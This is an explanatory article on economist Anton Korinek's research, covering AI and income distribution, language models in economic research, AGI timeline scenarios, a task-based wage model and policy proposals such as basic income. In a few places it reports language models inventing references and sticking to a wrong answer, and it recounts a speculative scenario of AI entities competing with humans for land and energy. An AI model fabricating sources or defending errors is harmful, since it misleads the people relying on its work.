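# Anton Korinek's move from AI and inequality to the economics of near-term AGI

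## From AI and inequality to the prospect of AGI

Anton Korinek is an Austrian-born economist who studies how advanced artificial intelligence would affect wages, growth and the distribution of income. He earned a master's degree from the University of Vienna in 2000 and a doctorate from Columbia University in 2007. His early research was on financial crises. In 2018 he joined the University of Virginia, where he has taught in the economics department and the Darden School of Business. By late 2026 he was heading research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

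Korinek taught himself to program as a teenager and studied neural networks, the brain-inspired systems behind most modern AI, according to *Anton Korinek* (Sablik 2025), an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine. When these networks improved quickly in the early 2010s, he began to ask how much of the brain's work they might eventually do. He says his professional turn to AI came in 2015, with the birth of his first child.

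### Some vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform all the tasks humans can or, under narrower definitions, all the cognitive ones. AGI in the narrower sense would still leave paid work for roofers and nurses until robots could do the physical parts of those jobs. Transformative AI means AI whose economic effects are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not any single system qualifies as AGI.

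Economists classify new technologies by how they affect demand for workers. Under a test that dates to John Hicks in 1932, a technology is labor-augmenting if employers want more labor at the same wage, and labor-saving if they want less. Software that lets an accountant serve twice as many clients at half the fee may lead firms to want more accountants, but software that does the accounts without an accountant will not.

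Much depends on whether machines complement workers or substitute for them. Two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits the value of the other, as a shortage of drivers limits the value of trucks. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as a self-driving system can replace a driver. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Inputs count as complements when the elasticity is below 1, and for perfect substitutes it is infinite.

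The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, which Korinek puts at roughly two-thirds. Capital accumulation is the growth of the stock of machines, computers and buildings through saving and investment. It normally raises wages, because workers with more equipment produce more. But wages and the labor share can move in opposite directions, which matters a great deal once machines can do everything a worker does.

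### Who gains when machines replace workers

In December 2017 Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, published the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) expect AI to replace human labor more than assist it, and they see the distribution of income as the main economic challenge. They think economists must explain how progress can make everybody better off, not just show that it can.

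The argument begins by supposing that people could insure themselves against job-destroying inventions before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. Most would want this insurance, and when such an invention came, the winners would pay the losers under contract. No such market exists, because nobody can write a contract covering an invention that nobody has yet imagined, and the policies would have to span generations. A transfer to displaced workers therefore stands in for a payment that the winners would have made in a perfect market, which counters the usual complaint that redistribution interferes with the market.

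Even without insurance, compensation is possible in principle. An innovation lets the economy produce more from the same resources, so the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose. If a government can move money at no cost, it can fully compensate the losers and still leave the winners ahead. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. But compensation may not happen, and Korinek and Stiglitz regard the Luddites' resistance to textile machinery as a rational response from workers who were harmed and got too little compensation.

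The result weakens if transfers are costly. If taxing innovators reduces output enough, no transfer can fully compensate workers. When markets work badly, innovation can even leave everyone poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices, farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and their reduced spending then hurt urban workers too.

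In their account, inequality rises through two channels. The first is the surplus that innovators earn. When rare skills, patents or a head start keep rivals out, innovators earn more than it cost them to innovate. Antitrust policy, shorter patents, publicly owned research or taxes on the excess can spread this surplus more widely. The second channel is changes in the prices of labor, capital and land. Self-driving cars would depress drivers' pay, while AI has already raised the pay of computer scientists who work on it. Capital owners can also collect a windfall from a machine they did nothing to invent.

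To study this second channel, Korinek and Stiglitz use a deliberately stark model:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output Y comes from capital K and from labor, which is the sum of human labor H and machine labor M. The main assumption is that a unit of machine labor perfectly replaces a unit of human labor, which is why the two are added. Doubling all inputs doubles output, and each input earns what its last unit adds to production.

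Now add one unit of machine labor. It earns exactly what it adds to output, so nothing is left over for anyone else. Yet labor has become more plentiful and capital relatively scarce, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. The two changes must cancel:

(H + M) · F<sub>LL</sub> + K · F<sub>KL</sub> = 0

The first term is the loss on the existing wage bill, and the second is the gain to capital. In an invented example, output is the square root of the product of capital and labor, with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Output is 100, and workers and capital owners get 50 each. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.50, and the machine earns about 0.50. The 100 humans together lose about 0.25, and the capital owners gain the same amount.

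In the long run, higher returns attract investment, and capital accumulates. Because the economy can now build both its capital and its labor, it can grow exponentially by accumulating more of each, without further invention. In the simplest case, capital keeps pace with the growing labor force of humans and machines, and the wage returns to its original level. In the invented example, with 400 units of each input, output is 400 and the 100 humans still earn 50 in total. Their share of income has dropped from 50 percent to 12.5 percent and approaches zero as the machines multiply, though no worker is poorer in absolute terms.

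This benign outcome disappears if production also needs a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply nobody can increase. People and machines then compete for it, its price rises, real wages fall, and the owners of the fixed factor end up with the gains. Housing has a similar effect even where factories need no land, since richer buyers take the central sites and workers commute from the outskirts. But because a tax on land does not reduce its supply, a government can tax the owners' gains and pass them to workers without discouraging any useful activity.

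So the paper's optimism depends heavily on what tax authorities can observe and what is politically possible. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that to tax capital without discouraging investment, a government would have to separate the windfall on old equipment from the return on new equipment. They mostly leave politics aside, but warn that rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution. Their fallback for a country that cannot make direct transfers is to limit the life of patents and tax capital to fund support for workers. This works only if the supply of capital does not shrink too much in response.

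They also treat unemployment separately from low pay. They reject the idea that the number of jobs is fixed, but see two sound reasons why machines could still put people out of work. First, wages may not fall far enough, because employers who cut pay risk resentment and slack effort. In the extreme case, a worker's output is worth less than the cost of staying alive, so no employer can profitably pay a wage that keeps the worker fit for the job. Second, jobs may disappear faster than people can find new ones or learn new skills. They add that if work also gives people meaning, subsidizing jobs may do more good than a flat cash grant.

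The last part of the paper spends several pages on AI that surpasses human intelligence, a subject Korinek and Stiglitz call "somewhat more speculative." In one scenario, the wealthy enhance themselves until they amount to a separate species. In the other, independent AI entities compete with humans for land and energy. These entities grow steadily better at producing goods and cheaper to copy, while the cost of raising a human child barely falls. As resource prices rise, the human population shrinks, which could happen without starvation if many people decide they cannot afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring humans from selling their share of scarce resources, which would create a kind of human "reservation." They note in a footnote that this plan assumes much smarter machines would respect property rights.

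### Twenty-five tasks for a language model

In 2017 a machine that could perfectly replace a worker was a theoretical assumption, but five years later Korinek could use a crude approximation of one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he began testing what large language models, which are systems trained to predict the next word of a text, could do for an economist. *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (Korinek 2023), dated 10 February, reports on 25 tasks in six areas. He mostly used a version of GPT-3, then the leading public model, and scored each task from 1 (experimental) through 2 (useful, with careful oversight) to 3 (highly useful).

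| Area | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Brainstorming; counterarguments | Evaluating ideas | – |
| Writing | Drafting from notes; editing; evaluating text; titles; tweets | – | – |
| Background research | Summarizing; formatting references; translating | Explaining concepts | Searching the literature |
| Coding | Translating code | Writing, explaining and debugging code | – |
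| Data analysis | Extracting data; reformatting data | Classifying text; reading sentiment; simulating human subjects | – |
| Mathematics | – | Setting up models | Deriving equations; explaining models |

Thirteen tasks earned the top score, nine the middle one and three the lowest. The model's failures were obvious. It invented articles when Korinek asked for references to less-cited work. It swapped the first and second theorems of welfare economics, which graduate students know, and stuck to the error when he objected. Given a standard consumer problem, it wrote the budget constraint correctly but got a derivative wrong, then produced what he called "largely gibberish".

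Korinek still found the model worth using, although he would never hire an assistant who made basic logical errors with great confidence. He reasoned that much of research consists of tasks too small to hand to a person, such as writing out the first-order conditions of a problem halfway through a paper, and that a model that answers in seconds is worth consulting on these even if it is sometimes wrong. His scores are subjective ratings, usually illustrated by one or two examples, and he had no control group and did not measure time saved. They are good evidence of how an experienced user judged the tools in early 2023, but weak evidence about productivity in general.

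From there he drew conclusions about cognitive work in general. For the time being, models had a comparative advantage in generating content and humans in judging it, so researchers would come to resemble advisers and managers. Later the need for human input would shrink. "Eventually, our AI research assistants will graduate and become researchers of their own," he wrote. He drew on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson," that building expert knowledge into AI systems helps for a while, but general methods with more computing power eventually outperform it, as happened in chess. The same might happen to economists, who spend their careers refining models by hand. Korinek called his long-term predictions "clearly speculative" but said that he was quite confident about the short and medium term.

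The journal version, *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek 2023), is a little more guarded. In February Korinek had written that AI systems "may be able to" produce superior economic models by themselves. By September he wrote in the introduction that "we cannot rule out" their producing superior research. Four referees had reviewed the paper in between, and his underlying view looks much the same.

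Korinek's assessment of the tools did change. In the December update, *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason*, Korinek (2024) described OpenAI's o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning, as a breakthrough in mathematics that no longer made the errors he had documented. He now advised colleagues to consider postponing some projects that better models would soon make easy, and he expected the bottleneck in research to move from producing papers to evaluating them.

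The next revision, *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek 2025), covers agents, which are systems that plan a task, use tools and carry it out over many steps. Korinek wrote that reasoning models could handle multi-step problems and formal proofs "at PhD level," and that agents could finish in under an hour a literature review that once took weeks. The best systems thus did well at literature search and derivations, two of the three tasks with the lowest score in 2023. Agents still fabricated citations, carried errors from one step to the next and could not yet investigate a question independently. These were the limits as of August 2025, and Korinek estimated that the half-life of particular tools was measured in months. He described Anthropic's Claude Code as by some measures the most powerful agent, and disclosed an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory board.

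### Three scenarios, each above 10 percent

By the end of 2023 Korinek was asking policymakers to plan for AGI. Writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, contrasted two views of the human brain. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can master, automation will keep pushing workers toward harder and more valuable work, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. If the brain is a computing device with a ceiling, machines will at some point reach it, and workers will have no harder tasks left to move into. He did not choose between them. He offered three scenarios instead:

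- **Business as usual:** AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, and displaced workers move into jobs that are on average more productive.
- **Baseline:** AI advances gradually and can perform all human work tasks after 20 years.
- **Aggressive:** the same happens within five years, which from December 2023 means by the end of 2028.

Korinek described himself as highly uncertain and gave each scenario a probability greater than 10 percent. These lower bounds add up to a little over 30 percent, and the rest could fall on any of the three scenarios or on a path he did not describe. His probability for AGI within five years could have been 11 percent or 50. His use of the word "baseline" suggests that he saw 20 years as the central case, but he gave it no higher figure. The lower bounds were enough for his purpose, since a government should plan for any upheaval with a one-in-ten chance of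 happening. He and Donghyun Suh also ran the three scenarios through a model of output and wages, in which wages collapse as AGI approaches.

Geoffrey Hinton, who laid much of the groundwork for deep learning, conjectured in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. Korinek reports this near the start of the article and notes that other researchers were skeptical. His two AGI scenarios match the ends of Hinton's range, though he does not say that he took them from it.

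### What he said about timing, and when

Korinek went further in *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, a Complexity Science Hub interview from his sabbatical in Vienna, where he called it "probable" that AI would match all human cognitive functions within the next decade. The page is undated, but his remark that useful general-purpose AI had been public for less than two years suggests the interview is from 2024.

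| Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Cites an expert median of about 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI; gives no date of his own | Korinek and Stiglitz |
| February 2023 | Gives no date; language models have begun a period of "weak competition" with cognitive workers | Korinek |
| December 2023 | AGI in 5 years, AGI in 20 years and business as usual each have a probability above 10 percent | Korinek |
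| 2024 | AGI probable within a decade; AI likely to do any teleworker's job within a few years | Complexity Science Hub |
| September 2025 | The leading labs' public timelines are "not too wrong," though it may take a little longer | Sablik |

Korinek's statements grow firmer, but they do not establish that his probability estimate rose, because "greater than 10 percent" in 2023 is compatible with "probable" in 2024. The statements also concern different things. The 2023 scenarios cover all human work tasks. In 2024 he was referring only to cognitive functions, and he considered robots able to do all physical work likely within 20 years. In 2025 he was answering a question about transformative AI, which he had just explained need not be AGI.

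Korinek's recollections of his early expectations are harder to reconcile. In 2025 he told Sablik that in 2015 he had expected very powerful AI "within the next couple of decades," then added that this meant potentially within his lifetime and almost certainly within his daughter's, a much vaguer timeframe. He had told the Complexity Science Hub that AI surpassing people at complex cognitive tasks "seemed distant" when he began his research, and recalled in the same interview that progress in the early 2010s had made him take seriously the chance of AGI arriving sooner than many expected.

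Twenty years can seem distant, so the two accounts do not flatly contradict each other. Both are recollections from nine or ten years later, after he had watched the field advance faster than almost everyone had forecast. The 2017 paper is better evidence because he wrote it close to the time, though not alone. It already treats superhuman AI as a serious possibility, but discusses it only in the final section and relies on other people's forecasts, which put it more than two decades away. That record is consistent with language models having convinced him that AGI was much closer, but not with their having first persuaded him that it was possible.

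He places that shift in September 2022, when a chatbot demonstration left him, as he told Sablik, "quite blown away" and convinced that powerful general-purpose systems would come much sooner than he had thought. This too is hindsight, but his work from the period supports it. Five months after the demonstration, he had finished the paper in which he warned economists that their own cognitive work might eventually become redundant.

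## The 2024 model of wages and output on the way to AGI

Korinek based his scenarios for policymakers on a formal model that he built with Donghyun Suh, then his doctoral student at Virginia. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they examine what happens to output and wages as AGI approaches. In their model wages can rise for a long time and then fall abruptly, possibly while some work still needs people. Whether this happens depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are and on whether investment keeps up with automation.

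### Tasks ranked by computing power

The model is task-based, meaning that output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. Economists often take their list of tasks from job descriptions, where teaching economics might count as one task. Korinek and Suh divide teaching into much smaller tasks, such as recalling theories, organizing a lecture, producing speech, understanding a student's question and reading faces. They call these atomistic tasks and assume that the list never changes.

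They rank the tasks by complexity, and their preferred measure is the number of arithmetic operations a machine needs for each. The ranking often differs from how hard people find the tasks. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows exponentially, in line with computing power.

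Φ, the automated share of tasks, rises with the index at a rate that depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. If complexity has no upper bound, some tasks always remain beyond the frontier. If it has a bound, the frontier eventually passes the hardest human task and Φ reaches 1. These cases match the two views of the brain that Korinek presented to policymakers in 2023. The unbounded case can also describe a society in which people refuse to hand some tasks to machines.

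### When labor stops being scarce

The production function combines all the tasks into total output Y:

Y = A · [ ∫ y(i)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> dΦ(i) ]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done, the integral adds up all tasks, and A is overall productivity. With p for the price of a task, the elasticity of substitution σ is

σ = − d ln[ y(i)/y(j) ] / d ln[ p(i)/p(j) ]

Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, so tasks are complements. At σ = 0.5, for example, firms cut their relative use of a task by about 5 percent when its relative price rises by 10 percent.

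Below the frontier, a unit of capital does exactly as much of a task as a unit of labor. Above it, only people can do the work. As long as labor is scarce, firms use machines wherever they can and save people for everything else. Capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets K/Φ, and labor L spreads over the rest, so each gets L/(1−Φ). A worker earns more than a unit of capital while the human tasks get less input than the automated ones, which is to say while

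K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

Past that point, firms send some workers back to tasks that machines can also do. A worker is then worth the same as one more machine, so the wage falls to the return on capital, and both equal A. The condition no longer depends on the elasticity, because there are more than enough people to do the remaining human tasks, however essential those tasks are.

### A worked example

The paper's simulations start from A = 0.5, σ = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608, with the last two numbers chosen to give a labor share of 66 percent. At σ = 0.5 the formulas for output and the wage w reduce to

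Y = A / [ Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L ]

w = [ Y(1−Φ)/L ]² / A

Output is therefore 0.5/(0.080 + 0.154), or about 2.14, and the wage is about 1.40. The table shows what happens if machines take over more tasks while the capital stock stays at 4.6.

| Automated share Φ | Capital per automated task | Labor per human task | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.608 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
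| 0.70 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.82 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, 18 percent of tasks still require people, but the wage has fallen by almost two-thirds and output has risen by 31 percent. Further automation without new capital adds nothing to output, because firms would only be swapping one input for another of equal value.

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage. It uses plentiful capital for tasks that used to require scarce labor, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds the same workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is larger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels, so the wage rises and then falls as automation increases. With capital fixed at 4.6, the formula puts the peak at Φ of about 0.58, so the simulated economy starts just past it.

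That starting point is open to dispute. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also finds a wage-maximizing labor share, which in a competitive economy with constant returns depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. But it estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages, which puts the present economy before the peak. In the worked example, wages peak at a labor share of about 71 percent, not far above the starting 66 percent, so a modest change in the parameters could move the economy to the other side of the peak.

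The fall is steeper when tasks are stronger complements. In another illustration, with σ at 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by roughly 85 percent. Korinek later showed this case in his lecture *The economics of transformative AI* and warned that it reflects one set of parameter values.

### The race between automation and saving

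Capital grows as automation raises its return, because a higher return encourages saving. In the model, people add to capital as long as its return exceeds 14 percent, the sum of a 4 percent discount rate for impatience and 10 percent depreciation.

If capital could adjust instantly until its return fell back to 0.14, the wage in the example would be 2.20 at Φ = 0.70 and 4.95 at Φ = 0.82, instead of 1.17 and 0.50. But the economy would need about 9 units of capital in the first case and 27 in the second, compared with 4.6 at the start. Korinek and Suh prove that the actual wage lies between the fixed-capital and instant-capital values for any household that plans its saving optimally. At Φ = 1 both values equal A, because capital can then do everything people do and more saving cannot make labor scarce.

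For the unbounded case they use a Pareto distribution, under which the share of tasks that still need people shrinks by a constant percentage each year. This percentage, λg, is the product of how quickly the tail of complex tasks thins out (λ) and how fast the automation index grows (g). Its effect on wages depends on how fast capital can grow in the long run:

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18

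In this formula, ρ is the discount rate, δ is depreciation, and η, set at 2, measures how reluctant people are to consume less now so they can consume more later.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 percent | Twice the rate of the fall |
| 9 to 18 percent | Twice the gap between 18 percent and the rate of the fall |
| More than 18 percent | None; the wage settles at 0.50 |

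In the model, faster automation raises wages up to a rate of 9 percent, because there is more capital than the automated tasks can use. Above 9 percent, capital accumulates too slowly to supply the newly automated tasks, and wage growth falls as the rate rises, reaching zero at 18 percent.

The labor share can fall even as wages rise. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 12 percent a year, wages grow by 12 percent and output by 18 percent, so the labor share falls toward zero. The March 2024 text states that the labor share converges to one throughout the middle range, which contradicts the growth rates in the same proposition.

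In the March text of the abstract, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if the distribution of tasks has a thick enough tail, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) edition they write that this happens if automation is slow enough. The second wording was already in use in March, when Marginal Revolution quoted it in a blog post, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The result is the same under both wordings, because a thicker tail and a slower index both lower λg. Korinek later cited an NBER version dated May 2024. That month, in his dissertation, *Labor Market Implications of Technological Change*, Suh (2024) again concluded that wage growth can last if capital accumulation outpaces automation, but not if machines can do every task. By November 2026, the economics index RePEc listed three working-paper editions from 2024 and no journal version on its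 page *Donghyun Suh*.

### Four simulations

In the business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow almost as fast, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks left to humans falls linearly to zero over 20 years. Machines therefore take a growing percentage of the remaining tasks each year, from 5 percent in the first year to 10 percent with ten years left and 20 percent with five left. This rate eventually exceeds any sustainable growth rate of capital. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, after which the economy grows at 18 percent a year.

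If AGI arrives in five years, the rate is already 20 percent in the first year. Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner.

The last simulation was not among the three scenarios to which Korinek had given probabilities in 2023. In it, a burst of progress automates a large block of tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains unautomated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as in the five-year case, but capital keeps accumulating, and around year nine there is enough to make labor scarce again. Wages then start to rise from their floor of 0.50, well below their starting level of 1.40.

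The 18 percent growth rate comes from the formula for capital growth above, so it depends on the choice of A, which in a fully automated economy is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Setting A to 0.40 instead of 0.50 would give 13 percent growth, and 0.30 would give 8 percent. Korinek and Suh call their value standard in the literature, but nobody has observed a fully automated economy to check it against. Their formula also implies that people save 56 percent of output, including spending to replace worn-out machines.

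In his lecture, Korinek said he had no idea whether growth would reach 20 or 50 percent, and suggested asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. At 18 percent annual growth, doubling would take about four years. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* nevertheless lists the simulations among the benchmarks for its most extreme case, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

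### Minerals, priests and unequal workers

A fixed factor, such as minerals, makes the outlook for workers much worse, as it did in Korinek's 2017 paper with Stiglitz. Each additional machine has fewer minerals to work with, so the return on capital falls until people stop adding capital, while the automation frontier keeps moving. If minerals earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor loses its scarcity after 25. In the long run, growth stops and the wage falls to 0.14, the minimum return people will accept on capital. Wages can rise again in another extension, where machines also automate research.

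Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, labor would stay scarce, and wages could grow even after machines became able to do everything. But these jobs may not stay reserved for people. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people could become hard to defend, and a robot priest might become difficult to tell from a human one.

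A government could go further and slow automation. Wages grow fastest when the human share of tasks shrinks by 9 percent a year. In the 20-year scenario, a government seeking to maximize wage growth would leave automation unrestricted until about year 14 and then slow it. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but eventually the economy would produce a tiny fraction of what it could with full automation.

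All workers are identical in the main model. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, the automation frontier passes them one after another. Workers it has passed earn A, the same as a machine, while workers still ahead of it can earn more as machines multiply. If skill has no upper limit, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more and nearly everyone else eventually earns A. People with the most training lose the most when the frontier reaches them.

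The main model also lets old capital switch to new tasks at once. But computing hardware takes time to build, so after a sudden advance people may keep doing work that machines could do. Wages then fall gradually as firms install the hardware. Once machines have taken over all of those tasks, further investment raises wages again.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs have new titles but recombine old atomistic tasks. This is their reply to economists who often object that technology creates new kinds of work. A prompt engineer, for example, defines a goal, writes a request, reads the result and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models.

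The reply is a good answer to the hope that new jobs would protect wages after full automation, because machines could do every part of those jobs too. It is weaker for the transition, when new jobs may increase demand for the atomistic tasks that machines cannot yet do, even if they add no new ones to the list. The model excludes this shift toward human work because it fixes the weight of each task. Korinek is right, though, that no economic law guarantees such a shift. In his lecture he described labor's central role as an empirical regularity of the past 200 years.

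Korinek and Suh also assume that the automation frontier advances at a pace set outside the economy. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 model, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes it, automation partly corrects itself because displaced workers push wages down, and cheaper labor gives firms less reason to automate. Korinek and Suh include part of this response, since their firms rehire people for automatable tasks once wages have fallen far enough, but low wages never slow the frontier. This feedback would probably not rescue workers anyway. *The AI Layoff Trap* allows wages to adjust and still finds too much automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, forces inside the model shrink the range of human tasks. When tasks are complementary and there is no new capital, wages in that model also rise at first, and displacement then cancels the gain.

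The treatment of machine productivity is harder to defend. More computing power lets machines do new tasks but never makes them better or cheaper at the old ones. In the worked example, doubling what each machine can do would raise the wage at Φ = 0.70 from 1.17 to about 2.19, and labor would stay scarce until machines did 90 percent of tasks instead of 82. The main simulations may therefore show wages collapsing too early. They also leave out improvements in what people can do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can survive even as automation nears completion, if technology augments workers strongly enough or capital per worker grows enough. After full automation, however, better machines raise the return on capital but leave the wage at A.

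The dates also refer to all work, including physical work. Korinek estimated in his lecture that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive, and said not to expect a dramatic takeoff in growth if AI matches or exceeds humans only in that part. A chatbot that outperformed every office worker in five years would therefore not be enough by itself to bring about the five-year scenario.

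Finally, a single household in the model supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When its wage in the worked example falls from 1.40 to 0.50, its total income still rises from 2.14 to 2.80. It therefore has no reason to want slower automation, and Korinek and Suh note that the market outcome in their baseline is the best one possible. A family that owned no capital would lose 64 percent of its income. Other economists have begun to address this omission. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo that connects automation to the concentration of wealth. Korinek and Suh's extension on unequal skills covers differences in pay but not in capital ownership, and they list a fuller analysis of distribution among the next steps.

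## Policy proposals and work with AI organisations, 2023–2026

Alongside his three scenarios in December 2023, Korinek urged policymakers to stress-test their economic and financial institutions against each scenario and reform any that would fail. He proposed that expert teams keep revising the odds of each scenario by tracking AI benchmarks, investment, adoption by firms and, later, productivity and employment figures. He also suggested small basic incomes that governments could scale up when necessary. These would cost little if AGI never arrived, and if it did, governments would already have a way to get money to everyone. However, governments would have to expand the payments just as wages, their main source of tax revenue, were falling.

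Nine months later, Korinek (2024) went further in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, assuming that AGI would arrive in the foreseeable future, with capable robots soon after. He listed eight challenges for governments. Three of them, income distribution, macroeconomic policy and market power, are closest to his own research. The others are education, political stability, intellectual property, the environment and global AI governance.

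On income distribution, Korinek worries that social insurance depends on jobs. People earn pensions through decades of employment, and in many countries they get health coverage through work. He wants support that does not depend on work, such as a universal basic income. A government can tax the winners within its own country to pay for it. But a poor country that relies on exporting labor-intensive goods could lose that trade to machines owned abroad, and no global institution could tax the owners on its behalf.

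If machines did most of the work, macroeconomic policy would need new instruments. Central banks use unemployment to judge how much spare capacity the economy has, and therefore where inflation is heading. Unemployment would then be a poor guide to either, and Korinek suggests measuring how intensively firms use their computers and robots instead. Demand could also shift from household consumption to investment in chips and energy, so the economy might keep growing while many people had too little to live on.

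### Steering innovation while wages still matter

One of Korinek's proposals is to influence which technologies people invent. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), Korinek and Stiglitz started from the premise that every able-bodied worker should have a well-paid job, either because jobs give people meaning or for political reasons.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), in slides for *Steering Technological Progress*, split the effect of an innovation on wages into two parts. With F for output, A for technology and ℓ for labor, the change in the wage is

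F<sub>ℓA</sub> = F<sub>ℓ</sub> · (F<sub>A</sub>/F) + F̄<sub>ℓA</sub>

The first term is what workers would gain if everyone shared the extra output in proportion to current income. The second is redistribution between workers and other owners of resources, which adds up to zero across the economy. In an invented example, workers get 60 percent of income, and an innovation raises output by 1 percent but redistributes 3 percent of workers' pay to capital owners. Overall, wages fall by 2 percent and capital income rises by 5.5 percent.

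The innovator has no reason to consider the workers' loss. If compensating them is costly, the government may do better to discourage the innovation and accept somewhat lower output.

In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with augmented-reality devices, which could guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. He proposes lowering taxes on labor, possibly taxing technology that only replaces workers, judging public research funding partly by its effect on jobs, and giving workers a say in which technology their employers adopt.

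Much of this requires officials to predict which technologies will help workers. By Korinek's own criteria, the answer depends partly on how much more people buy when a product becomes cheaper, which is hard to know before the product exists. General-purpose AI makes prediction harder because the same language model can coach a call-center worker or replace her. *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team would explore whether the company could steer its technology toward complementing workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. Lower taxes on labor mostly avoid this problem, since they make workers cheaper relative to every machine and don't require officials to predict which technologies will help.

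In the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology devalues labor, then shrink beyond a critical threshold. Past that threshold, they argue, governments should rely more on redistribution, and innovation policy should aim less at making workers productive and more at improving people's lives. Their abstract no longer includes the premise that everyone should have a well-paid job.

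### Phasing out work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) had already considered what should happen after that threshold. They define labor as economically redundant when a machine that replaces a worker costs less than keeping the worker alive. They published the paper in August 2022, a month before the chatbot demonstration that shortened Korinek's timelines, so his most radical advice about jobs predates his belief that AGI was close.

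Korinek and Megan Juelfs, also at Virginia, imagine a planner who maximises total well-being by weighing what each person's work produces against the leisure they give up. As machines produce more income and human work becomes less valuable, the planner lets people stop working, starting with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Welfare systems that make low earners work for their benefits do the reverse. Generous benefits also help people who stay in work, because employers must offer better pay and conditions when fewer people want jobs.

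While wages still matter, Korinek and Juelfs would target benefits at those who need them most. Once most people need support, targeting is less useful, and they prefer an unconditional basic income. In the INET essay, Korinek suggests a "Seed Universal Income" that would grow automatically with non-labor income, much like the small basic income he recommended in 2023.

Korinek told Sablik that people could still work if they wanted to, even if robots could do any job for a penny a day. Those who found meaning in work would do it for a penny, much as retirees volunteer now. On this view, governments should encourage work only if people underestimate how much it benefits them or if it also benefits others, for example through friendships that form only when several people turn up.

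Ben Charoenwong, then at the National University of Singapore's business school, observed in his *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"* that these prescriptions rest on a utilitarian view. Someone who thinks society owes people a productive role, not just an income, could reject them even if the economics were right.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School suspects that a large, permanent basic income would do too little to help a society in which most people had lost their careers. He would consider using tax revenue to top up earnings, including for meaningful work that pays little today, and creating jobs through public investment in fields such as space. Korinek would reply that such subsidies make sense only if people undervalue work or their work benefits others. Weinzierl acknowledges that it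 may be impossible to know the full effects of a large basic income until a country tries one.

### Replacing the tax on labor

Paying people who no longer earn wages requires revenue from somewhere else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a labor tax could still raise as the labor share s declines. If ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when the tax rises, the most it can raise as a share of output is

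R/Y = s / (1 + εs)

The table uses an illustrative value of 0.5 for ε.

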